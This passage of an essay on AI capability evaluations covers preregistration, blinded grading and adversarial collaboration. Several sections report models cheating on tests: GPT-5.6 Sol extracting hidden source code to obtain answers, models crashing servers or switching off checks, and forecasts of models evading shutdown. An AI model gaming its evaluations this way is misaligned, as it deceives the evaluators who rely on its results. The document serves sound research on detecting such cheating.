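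If the limit on uplift for the primary outcome had been a doubling of the success rate, this trial would have failed to show that the models were safe, because its interval for that outcome also extends to 2.62. With a fivefold limit, it would have succeeded. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* offers one possible basis for choosing the limit. The forecasters it surveyed associated a fivefold uplift in such a trial with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. Some governments would consider a much smaller increase unacceptable, so a plan should state the limit and who chose it.

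In the same survey, Hong and colleagues report, forecasters predicted that 12% of participants would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Recording predictions in advance makes it harder for anyone to claim later that the result was obvious. The predictions also show that the trial could contradict the prevailing view, although AI companies, which had helped to pay for the trial, might welcome this particular surprise.

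### Evidence from medicine and psychology

Medicine adopted registration long before AI researchers considered it. The American registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and now has more than half a million entries (Vaccaro, 2026, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*). *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Researchers found a significant benefit on the primary outcome in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%), but in only 2 of the 25 published later (8%), when they had to register that outcome in advance.

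Other things besides registration changed between the two periods. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, for example, which left new treatments less room to help. But the drop from 57% to 8% is large, and we would expect such a drop if earlier researchers had often picked their main outcome after seeing the data.

Psychologists turned to registration after many well-known findings failed to replicate. In one large project that Vaccaro describes, 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. Some journals now offer registered reports, in which reviewers assess the plan and the journal agrees to publish before anyone has results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. Results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and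 44% of the registered reports.

Registration alone probably does not explain that whole difference. A registered report also guarantees publication even if the results are null, and researchers may choose the format for ideas they already doubt. An AI evaluator who registers a plan but can still withhold the results would get only part of the benefit.

The bias may also run in a different direction than it did in drug trials and psychology. Drug companies and psychologists mostly wanted positive findings, so registration produced more null results. An evaluator of AI models may prefer to find a dangerous capability or to find none, depending on who is paying and what the developer has already announced. Registration should reduce whichever error the evaluator was inclined to make, so it could lead to more findings of danger.

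Researchers often depart from their preregistered plans without telling readers. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen et al., 2021) checked 27 preregistered studies in a leading psychology journal. Only two followed their plans completely, and only one disclosed every deviation. *COMPare* (Goldacre et al., 2019) checked 67 trials in five top medical journals and found that 58 had misreported their outcomes badly enough to need a correction letter. The journals published only 23 of those letters.

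A registration therefore protects readers only if someone compares it with the final report. For AI trials, the funder or a journal's reviewers could do this. Hong and colleagues made the comparison easy by publishing their registration, statistical plan and analysis code.

### Registering tests of AI models

Tests without human participants may need preregistration even more, because an evaluator can rerun them for very little money. Vaccaro showed how much the choices matter by testing language models for anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. She ran 2,430 versions of the experiment, varying the model, the instructions, the wording and the treatment of outliers. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse effect. A researcher could have reported only three models that agreed and called the finding robust. A test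 of hacking skill involves many of the same choices, although anchoring itself is not a dangerous capability.

Researchers using Vaccaro's template must record the exact version of each model, its settings, the full text of the instructions, and the rules for discarding or retrying failed runs. They must also disclose how many sets of instructions they tried beforehand, since they may have registered the set that happened to give the expected answer.

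In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues set out a broader protocol in six phases. The evaluator states the test's purpose, chooses methods and plans the analysis, then registers the plan before collecting data. The final report must explain every departure from the plan. Carro and colleagues argue that this is especially valuable when the developer and the evaluator belong to the same organisation or share interests. They also say that the UK AI Security Institute already uses preregistration and that it speeds up the institute's work.

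People object that registration takes too much work at the start and prevents exploration. Carro and colleagues reply that planning early is cheaper than running an expensive trial and then finding that it had too few participants, and that researchers may still explore if they label the results as exploratory. They concede that their protocol doesn't suit very short deadlines or uplift trials, and they think uplift trials should follow the established practices of psychology and the social sciences.

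Clinical medicine offers a better template for uplift trials. Hong and colleagues followed CONSORT, a reporting standard for randomised trials, and a pharmaceutical guideline that requires researchers to define exactly which difference they are estimating and how they will account for participants who drop out. The guideline was written for drugs, which don't change during a trial, whereas AI models can.

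AI models can change during a trial. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who had run such trials, and the interviewees described this as one of the main difficulties. One solution they proposed is to keep the same version of the model for the whole trial. That makes the treatment easy to define, but nobody may be using that version by the time the result is published.

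Hong and colleagues instead let participants use new releases from the same three companies. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about two weeks before the trial ended, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 less than a week before. The trial therefore measured the benefit of access to whatever those companies offered that summer, and its result cannot be attributed to any one model. A trial can be preregistered with either approach if the plan states the rule for new releases. METR proposes running a large trial about every six months, covering several models at once, to check the quicker tests that companies run before each release.

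Elicitation is harder to fix in advance, because finding what works takes trial and error. The usual remedy in machine learning is to explore on one set of tasks and measure on another, and Carro and colleagues suggest a similar split. The evaluator could register how much effort will go into exploration, such as two engineers for three weeks, then freeze the method and run it once on tasks it has held back. Results from any exploration after the final scoring are exploratory, even if they are alarming.

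In an uplift trial, participants do much of the elicitation themselves. Four in ten people in Hong's AI group never gave a model an image, although a photograph might have helped it spot a mistake. All participants had four hours of training in using AI. A plan can specify the training, but it cannot establish how well people will use models after a year of practice. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that people confuse that question with how useful a model is today, and wanted studies to separate the two.

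### Plans too dangerous to publish

A detailed plan for a test of bioweapons knowledge could help someone make a weapon. OpenAI withheld its tasks and most of its scoring rules for this reason. Hong and colleagues could publish more because their tasks used harmless materials, but other trials will not always be able to do the same.

One option is sealed registration, in which the evaluator deposits the full plan with a trusted third party, such as a government institute or an ethics board, and publishes a dated cryptographic hash of it. After the trial, the third party compares the report with the plan and lists the differences publicly, in terms that are safe to publish. PREP-Eval already allows a registration to be kept private and shared only with secure third parties or review boards.

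Much of the plan does not need to be sealed. The dispute over OpenAI's trial was about whether total accuracy was the main outcome, how many comparisons to correct for and what threshold to use. OpenAI could have published its decisions on all three in advance without revealing anything about biology. A public summary could refer to "task 3" and "a score of 8 or more", and give the sample size, the rule for dropouts and the largest uplift the evaluator would call tolerable. Only the tasks and scoring rules would remain sealed.

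The public summary would also reveal that a trial exists. Of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with interviewees, three were unlikely ever to be published, for security or commercial reasons. If evaluators had to register every trial and later report at least whether it met its primary outcome, a developer could not run several and announce only the one whose result it preferred.

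If the file is never unsealed, readers have to rely on the third party to check that the evaluator followed the plan. The record in psychology and medicine suggests that readers should not rely on the researchers alone for this. The third party should also read the plan before the trial begins and reject it if it is vague. For example, "We will compare accuracy between the groups" would leave open nearly every choice that critics of the GPT-4 trial disputed.

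An evaluator can also register a plan that makes one verdict almost certain. A trial with 25 people in each group and a significance threshold of 0.001 will usually find no significant effect, and registering those numbers would not make the null result more informative. Publishing the sample size and threshold in advance would at least let critics object before the trial, when the evaluator could still recruit more people.

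## Blinded grading and the scoring of disputed runs

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and got three very different estimates of its 50% time horizon from one set of runs. The 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured in the hours a person would need. A ten-hour horizon does not mean that the model can run for ten hours, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

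The results differed because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. METR detected cheating more often with this model than with any other public model it had tested on the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
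| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure puts the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest would put it far ahead of both. A few disputed runs can make this much difference because, according to The Decoder, only five of the test's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more.

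METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones, partly because of the long-term trend and partly because of other test scores that OpenAI had shared. Relying on those scores makes METR's conclusion less independent of OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff also had to approve the post. METR said that they were checking for confidential information and that the review changed no conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information.

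### The rule and the individual run

METR wrote that its result depended on how cheating was detected and how it was treated. Detecting cheating means judging individual runs, and blinded grading, in which graders don't know which model they are scoring, can keep their expectations from influencing that judgement. Treating it means applying a rule about what counts as success, which an evaluator can set before the test. Blinding doesn't determine which rule to use, and blinded graders would still get three different horizons from three different rules.

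Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, but it may have cheated because that was quicker. Leaving out the runs with cheating assumes that they resemble the rest, but models may cheat most on the tasks they find hardest. Leaving them out also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success credits the model with a skill that the task was not meant to measure.

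METR's standing rule is to count cheating as failure, so nobody can reasonably accuse it of choosing that rule to get 11.3 hours. A different rule would make sense for some danger claims, since a model that breaks into the grading system has shown some hacking skill. An evaluator could register two outcomes, "solved as intended" and "reached the goal by any means", and say in advance which one the danger threshold applies to. If both results fall on the same side of the threshold, the dispute doesn't affect the conclusion. Results as far apart as 11 and 270 hours would often fall on opposite sides, and then the best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again.

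### What graders have to decide

Hamin and Edelman, of CAISI, searched the agency's old test transcripts for cheating and sorted what they found into two categories. In solution contamination, the model finds information that gives away the answer, such as a published walkthrough or a later version of the code it is supposed to repair. In grader gaming, it exploits a gap in the automatic scoring, for example by switching off the checks its work should pass.

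Successful cheating of any one type appeared in at most 0.3% of transcripts on two public benchmarks. The rate was 4.8% on an internal benchmark of software flaws, because models crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. The true rates could be higher, since the search may have missed some cases.

The crashed servers show why two careful graders might disagree. Crashing a server is a real attack, and a grader could accept it if the instructions did not rule it out. CAISI's *Background* defines cheating by what the evaluator intended, whether or not the model understood that intent. Under this definition, graders don't have to guess the model's motives, but they still have to work out what the task's author intended.

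Graders cannot settle whether a disputed run involved cheating by asking the model. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to cheat on some cyber tasks, and that models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

Blinding matters even when a program checks the answer. The program can confirm that a model retrieved the hidden string from a target computer, but someone has to judge whether it did so legitimately. A grader who has read that GPT-5.6 Sol cheats more than other models may examine its runs more closely than theirs. A model's reputation as a brilliant hacker may also lead a grader to mistake a forbidden shortcut for ingenuity.

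### How much blinding matters in medicine

The best evidence comes from clinical trials in which two sets of assessors judged the same outcome, only one of which knew which treatment each patient had received. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, pooled 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. For each set of assessors in each trial, they calculated an odds ratio, the odds of a bad outcome with the new treatment divided by the odds without it. They then divided the unblinded assessors' odds ratio by the blinded assessors'. A result of 1 would mean no bias, and a result below 1 would mean the unblinded assessors judged the new treatment more favourably.

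The pooled figure was 0.64 (95% interval 0.43 to 0.96), so assessors who knew the treatment exaggerated its benefit by 36% on average. Yet the two sets of assessors typically agreed on 78% of patients, and in the median trial, reclassifying 3% of patients would have removed the bias.

A similar shift could change the result of an AI test. Suppose a new model succeeds in 30 of 100 runs and an older one in 20 of 100. The odds ratio is 1.71, and chance could easily explain the difference. If a grader who expects the new model to be better passes six more of its runs (3% of all 200), the odds ratio rises to 2.25 and the difference becomes statistically significant.

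The bias seemed largest where assessors had most room for judgement. The pooled figure was 0.55 for clearly subjective outcomes, such as how well a patient was functioning, and 0.93 for moderately subjective ones, though this difference could be due to chance. The bias could also run against the new treatment, as in a trial comparing a new pill with an intravenous form of the same drug, where the unblinded assessors strongly favoured the intravenous form. Hróbjartsson and colleagues attribute the bias to the assessors' predispositions, which vary from trial to trial, and advise against using the average to correct a trial's results. AI evaluators may expect either danger or safety, so a reader could not correct their results afterwards either.

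Later evidence is mixed. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports similar bias in two further analyses of subjective outcomes, one of measurements on a scale and one of the time until an event. But when it compared trials with blinded assessors to other trials without them, it found almost no average difference (a ratio of 1.01). Moustgaard (2020) examined 142 meta-analyses and also found no evidence of an average effect from a lack of blinding. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* did not find an average effect for unblinded assessors of drugs' side effects either, even when the outcomes were subjective.

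These null results come from comparing different trials, whose patients and treatments may differ in ways that hide a bias. When two assessors judge the same patients, those differences mostly disappear. *The impact of blinding on trial results* therefore rates confidence as moderate for the bias found within trials and low for the comparisons between trials. Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024) also concluded that unblinded assessors substantially overestimate effects on subjective outcomes. However, trials that use two sets of assessors may be unusual. There is good evidence that knowing the treatment can distort a subjective judgement, but weaker evidence on how often it does.

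Even a moderate bias would weaken corroboration. The outsider in the earlier example raises the alarm over 90% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones. If hearing the developer's claim turns one in three of its all-clears into alarms, those rates rise to about 93% and 53%, and the likelihood ratio of its alarm falls from 3 to 1.75.

### A procedure for a capability test

An evaluator could grade blind as follows:

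1. A coordinator who will not grade anything collects runs on the same tasks from the new model, two older models and human experts.
2. The coordinator removes the names of models and developers, dates, costs and automatic scores, puts every run into the same layout and shuffles them.
3. Two graders work separately from the same written rule and mark each run as a pass or a fail, noting any cheating.
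4. A third grader, who has not seen the first two verdicts, decides the runs on which they differ.
5. The coordinator reveals which run came from which source only after all the verdicts are final.

Including runs by the older models and the experts makes it harder for graders to guess which runs belong to the new model. It also provides a comparison, which was needed to assess Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview could surpass most skilled humans.

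The coordinator can also include tasks that have no honest solution. According to CAISI, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic have built impossible versions of common benchmarks. Any run that appears to succeed on one must involve cheating. If graders catch 18 of 20 such runs, they are probably missing about a tenth of this kind of cheating.

The evaluator should also report how often the two graders agreed. Simple percentages are misleading, because two graders who fail nearly everything will agree on most runs by chance. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

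κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of runs on which the graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one passes a run. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Suppose the graders mark 100 runs:

| | Grader B passes | Grader B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A passes | 20 | 10 | 30 |
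| Grader A fails | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The two graders agree on 85 of the 100 runs, so pₒ is 0.85. By chance they would both pass 0.30 × 0.25 of the runs and both fail 0.70 × 0.75, so pₑ is 0.60. Kappa is therefore 0.25/0.40, or about 0.63. The third grader scores the 15 runs on which the first two disagree.

Kappa is most useful for rare verdicts such as cheating. If each grader flags six runs out of 100, with only two in common, they agree on 92% of the runs, yet kappa is only 0.29. The evaluator would then need to rewrite the rule or retrain the graders.

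A high kappa does not show that the graders are unbiased. In the example with 200 runs, the grader who passed six extra runs would agree with a blind grader on 97% of the 200. Kappa would be 0.92, even though the extra passes were enough to change the conclusion. Two unblinded graders with the same expectations might agree even more closely.

### When graders can guess the source

Even with names removed, an experienced grader may recognise a model by its phrasing, its code comments or the order in which it tries things. Human experts are even easier to spot because they pause and mistype. Leaving out the models' written reasoning would hide some of this, but it could also remove evidence of cheating. One compromise is to grade the actions and results first, then give the reasoning to a separate reviewer who looks only for cheating.

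The evaluator can check the blinding by asking graders to guess the source of each run. With 200 runs divided equally among four sources, a grader guessing at random would get about 50 right, and 70 would be well above chance. But a grader might also guess correctly by reasoning that the best work probably came from the newest model. Asking graders to explain each guess helps to show whether they recognized the style or inferred the source from the quality.

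### The cost of expert graders

Few people can judge an advanced cyberattack or a plan for laboratory work, and some of them have ties to a developer. Blinding makes it safer to use them, because a grader cannot easily favour a company without knowing which runs belong to it.

By a rough estimate, the cost of grading is manageable. If each of 200 runs takes 45 minutes to grade, two graders need 300 hours in total, and a third needs about 23 more to settle disagreements on 15% of the runs. At an assumed $150 an hour, the total is about $48,000. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which also used blinded assessors, cost $1.9 million, about 40 times as much. But long agent transcripts could take several hours each to grade, which would multiply the cost.

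Grading only a sample of runs blind saves money, but Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using such a sample to check the unblinded grades, because the comparison has too little statistical power. If 3% of grades are biased, a sample of 50 runs will contain only one or two of them, too few to distinguish from ordinary disagreement. An evaluator would do better to blind every run that needs judgement and have a program grade the clear-cut ones.

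### Automated graders

Language models can grade far more cheaply than people. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of governments that includes Britain and the United States), tells evaluators to check automated grades against human ones on a representative sample. It also suggests using several graders and calculating how well they agree.

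A model used as a grader may give higher marks to answers from its own family, perhaps because they resemble what it would have written. Removing names may not prevent this, since the resemblance is in the text itself. An evaluator can measure this bias by having graders from two companies mark the same runs. Suppose company A's grader passes 60% of A's runs and 50% of B's, a gap of 10 points, while B's grader passes 54% of A's and 52% of B's, a gap of 2. The 8-point difference between these gaps is the two graders' combined bias. If blinded human graders pass 55% and 50%, a gap of 5, and their grades are accurate on average, then A's grader is biased toward its own family by 5 points and B's by 3. A real comparison would need enough runs to distinguish such gaps from chance.

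If a developer and an outsider both use the developer's model as the grader, any bias toward the developer's models will inflate both results, and the results will agree partly because they share a grader. A grader from a company with no model in the test avoids that problem, although models from different companies can share other errors.

### Who grades blind now

Some AI studies already report blinded grading. OpenAI reported it for its GPT-4 biology trial, and DeepSeek for its comparison of office work. In both studies, people graded finished answers.

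It is less clear whether reviewers of agent runs are blinded. AISI says it manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability evaluations, but not whether the reviewers know which model produced them. METR does not say either in its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Medical and psychological researchers also leave out such details. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* found that researchers in all 18 trials that relied on assessors' ratings claimed to have blinded the assessors, but those in five trials did not explain how.

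CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three AI models review each transcript and software combines their scores. The reviewers also see the intended solution and the run's original score. They may need the solution to recognise a leaked answer, but CAISI could withhold the original score until they have decided whether the model cheated.

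## Adversarial collaboration between sceptics and worried researchers

Blinded graders can apply a rule fairly, but someone still has to choose the tasks and write the rule. If only sceptics or only worried researchers make those choices, the other side can dismiss a result that contradicts its view. In an adversarial collaboration, people with opposed views design the study together and agree in advance what result would count against each side.

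The organiser first recruits people from both sides and asks each side to summarise the other's position fairly. The two sides then agree on a question that a study can answer. Before anyone collects data, each side writes down what it expects to happen and which results would change its mind. A neutral arbiter settles disputes about the design and may analyse the data. Both sides promise to publish together whatever the result, and they can set out any remaining disagreement in the joint paper.

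*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) surveyed 29 researchers from 13 adversarial collaborations. Most found the work harder than an ordinary study, often because the two sides argued at length over methods. But most thought the result was better than their other work, and 27 said they would do it again. Serious conflicts were rare. One arbiter avoided favouring either side by analysing the data without knowing which experimental condition was which. These answers are probably too favourable to the method, because everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a project.

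### Forecasts of catastrophe by 2100

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years.

Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, and the other two were experts. All 11 had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in a tournament the year before. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of them.

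The project lasted eight weeks, and the institute paid participants for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31. Participants argued in an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls.

The estimates changed little. The median sceptic's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were responding more to AI risk, so the sceptics' arguments may have contributed little to the change.

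In a closing survey, each side described the other's best arguments much as the other side did, so misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle. The two sides also agreed on more than their estimates suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work. The median sceptic put the chance of AI severely harming humanity within the next thousand years at 30%, and the median concerned participant put it at 40%. They disagreed much more about speed. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

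### Questions that 2030 could settle

The participants also looked for events that could happen by 2030 and would change their estimates. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. Participants made quick forecasts on 33 questions and spent about an hour each on four. For each question, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how likely a catastrophe would be if the event did not happen.

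| Event by 2030 | Chance of event: concerned | Chance of event: sceptics | Catastrophe if it happens / if not: concerned | Catastrophe if it happens / if not: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government requires testing before release | 80% | 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Evaluators find that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
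| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of catastrophe | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Two major powers are formally at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% |

The figures are group medians, so those in one row may come from different people. In the first row, the two groups disagreed sharply about whether the government would require testing, although the answer would not have changed the median participant's estimate of the risk of catastrophe in either group.

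The second question, whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would find these abilities in leading models, did the most to reduce the disagreement between the two sides. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators found the abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's to only 0.22%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If they did not, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to about 19 points.

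Blake thought the finding was 15% likely, and Yael thought it was 31.5% likely. With a compromise probability of 22%, the average gap after the answer is known is about 21.7 points, one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues' logarithmic measure puts the reduction at about 5%, or 1.2 points.

The reduction is small partly because people who forecast consistently do not expect their estimates to rise or fall on average. Yael's two possible future estimates, weighted by Yael's own forecast, average 0.315 × 30.5 + 0.685 × 19.4 = 22.9, which is Yael's current estimate. The gap is expected to narrow only because Blake thinks the finding is less likely than Yael does. If both had given it the same probability, the average gap in percentage points could not have shrunk. Two sides who want a test to bring them closer therefore need one whose result they predict differently and which would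 change at least one side's mind.

Each side also relied heavily on its own experts. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become much more worried, and for the concerned group it was whether the named safety researchers would become less worried. The median sceptic's view would not have changed if those researchers had changed their minds, and the question about safety researchers was the one expected to widen the disagreement most.

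Most of the questions remain open until the end of 2030, so it is too early to say which side forecast better. An earlier contest, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, offers little help, because superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*). The original report on the collaboration had "potential and pitfalls" in its subtitle, but the peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), is subtitled "Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration".

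### An experiment on consciousness

Supporters of two theories of consciousness tried the method on a question that an experiment could answer within a few years. According to global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, broadcasts it widely. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and the theory's supporters expect that network to be mainly at the back of the brain.

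The Cogitate Consortium ran the test. It showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each, and recorded their brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors or electrodes inside the brain (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*).

Supporters of both theories helped to design the experiment and agreed on the criteria for passing and failing, but neutral researchers collected and analysed the data. The neutral teams refined their analysis on a third of the participants and ran the final test on the rest. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published the plan in February 2023 in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, a few months before the consortium announced its first results.

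| Measurement | Workspace supporters predicted | Integrated information supporters predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where brain activity reveals what a person sees | The front | The back, with the front adding nothing | Both areas distinguished faces from objects, but only the back reliably showed which way a face was turned |
| Activity while an image is on screen | Bursts at the front when it appears and disappears | Sustained activity at the back | The front had bursts at the start but not at the end, and a few sites at the back stayed active |
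| Synchrony between areas | Brief, between the front and areas that respond to faces or objects | Sustained, within the back | The planned measure supported neither, and a second one found brief links of both kinds |

The strongest evidence against workspace theory was the lack of a burst at the end. None of the 655 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex recorded the predicted pattern, although the same analysis found it elsewhere in the brain. The main evidence against integrated information theory was the lack of sustained synchrony at the back of the brain.

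The dispute continued. The commentary *The Consciousness of Neuroscience* said of the first results that integrated information theory had not won, but that its rival, workspace theory, "certainly did worse". According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, the consortium declined to name a winner, and supporters of workspace theory published their own interpretation of the data.

Ferrante and colleagues had acknowledged that this could happen. Each theory has a mathematical or computational core that is hard to test directly, so its supporters can change their account of which brain areas matter and keep the core. But researchers who support neither theory still learned which specific predictions had failed. Testing has also continued. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to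 compare the two theories in mice and non-human primates.

### A better question for the method

No experiment could settle the forecasting project's main question, and events before 2030 are weak evidence about the rest of the century. The consciousness researchers could test clear predictions, but their theories could survive if those predictions failed. Both problems are much smaller for a claim that a model's present abilities are dangerous. Researchers can find out within months whether novices using a particular model can finish a particular task. If the novices succeed, someone who predicted failure also has less theory with which to explain the result away.

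None of the evaluators described so far reported designing a test this way. Boeree's *Anti-debate: Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball on AI policy* uses part of the method but does not test a model. In it, two commentators who disagreed about regulation had to make the best case for each other's views, attack their own and look for common ground.

For a capability test, the two sides could start from a trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, in which novices did harmless laboratory work that imitated building a virus. Suppose they recruit 200 novices, give them all internet access, and give half of them the model too. Both sides expect 10% of the internet-only group to succeed. Sceptics predict that 12% of the group with the model will succeed, and worried researchers predict 30%. For simplicity, assume that one of these two forecasts is right. The sceptics think the worried side's forecast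 has a 10% chance of being right, and the worried side thinks it has an 80% chance.

The sides also agree on a one in five chance that some unforeseen fault will make the trial meaningless, in which case each of the three results below is equally likely. They can then work out, and register before the trial, what each should believe afterwards:

| Lead of the group with the model | Chance if the sceptics are right | Chance if the worried side is right | Sceptics' belief in the worried side's forecast (from 10%) | Worried side's belief in its own forecast (from 80%) |
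|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points or less | 70% | 7% | 1% | 29% |
| 6 to 14 points | 24% | 19% | 8% | 76% |
| 15 points or more | 7% | 74% | 55% | 98% |

The sides start 70 points apart. A small lead brings them within about 28 points of each other and a large lead within about 43. A lead in the middle range changes little and would be a reason to recruit more people. If we give the worried side's forecast a 45% chance, halfway between the two sides' beliefs, the average gap after the trial is about 42 points, a reduction of 40%, compared with about 5% for Blake and Yael. The numbers are invented, but the gap shrinks more here because the sides expect different results and the result bears directly on what they disagree about.

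Designing a study jointly mainly protects against bias from shared expectations and from researchers' freedom in how to analyse the results, because each side has a reason to object to choices that favour the other. It does not stop tasks from leaking to the developer or the developer from choosing which version of the model to supply. Both sides also rely on the same data, so a fault in the task would mislead both, and their agreement should count as one finding rather than two.

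### When the losing side explains the result away

Very few people admit to losing an adversarial collaboration. About a third of the researchers Isch and colleagues surveyed reported that someone had changed their mind, a quarter reported that nobody had, and the rest said it was complicated. None of them said the results had favoured their opponent's view over their own. Some projects may have been draws, but five researchers complained that their opponents had not changed their minds enough.

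Participants in the forecasting project disagreed about how to interpret a positive finding before there was one. One sceptic said models might have the three abilities needed to escape human control "only barely", and that a positive finding would prompt people to improve their safeguards. Two concerned participants said the same finding would make them less worried, one because it would show that evaluators were doing their job. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that one version of the shutdown criterion was much harder to meet than the others and would take a team of human engineers.

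An agreed table makes it easy to see when someone refuses to change their mind, though it cannot force them to. Suppose the group with the model leads by 20 points and a sceptic who signed the table still gives the worried side's forecast a 10% chance. The sceptic then has to explain what went wrong with the trial and why the one-in-five allowance for faults was too low. Readers on neither side can judge that explanation, and they are probably the people the study is most likely to persuade.

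The worried side can also make an excuse, by saying that the next model will succeed where this one failed. That may well be true, so each side should state beforehand how much the result would change its forecast for the next model.

The sides may also agree on a test because it is easy to make predictions about, even if it matters little to either of them. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports on another adversarial collaboration about consciousness, warns that looking for a test on which every theory makes a prediction can lead researchers to a side issue. In the laboratory example, a sceptic might accept that novices can learn the techniques but believe that they could never obtain the materials for a weapon. The organiser can check for this by asking each side beforehand how much each result would change its belief in the danger claim itself, as the forecasting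 project did with its questions about 2030.

### Whom to recruit, and the cost

The researchers surveyed by Isch and colleagues advised choosing open-minded and respectful opponents. Such people are easier to work with, but they may not represent their side, which may ignore them if they change their minds. In the forecasting project, each group said it would be influenced most by its own experts, which is a reason to recruit people whom their own side trusts.

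A sceptic's agreement that a model is dangerous can also be strong evidence. If a sceptic would endorse the finding for 60% of dangerous models and only 5% of harmless ones, the endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 12, compared with 3 for the outsider in the earlier example. The endorsement is only this informative if the sceptic is hard to convince. A developer that made the danger claim should not choose the sceptics, because it could pick ones who already half agree.

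Sceptics can be biased too. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that the superforecasters had little to lose by admitting they were wrong, whereas safety researchers would have to accept that their work mattered less than they had thought. But in a test of a particular model, a sceptic who has publicly mocked the developer's claim may have just as much to lose.

The extra cost is modest next to the cost of a large trial. If the median hours were typical, the 22 forecasters spent about 1,200 hours in total, worth about $120,000 at an assumed $100 an hour, not counting the organisers' time. A trial with 200 people would cost about $2.5 million at the same cost per participant as the trial by Hong and colleagues, so that much negotiation would add about 5%.

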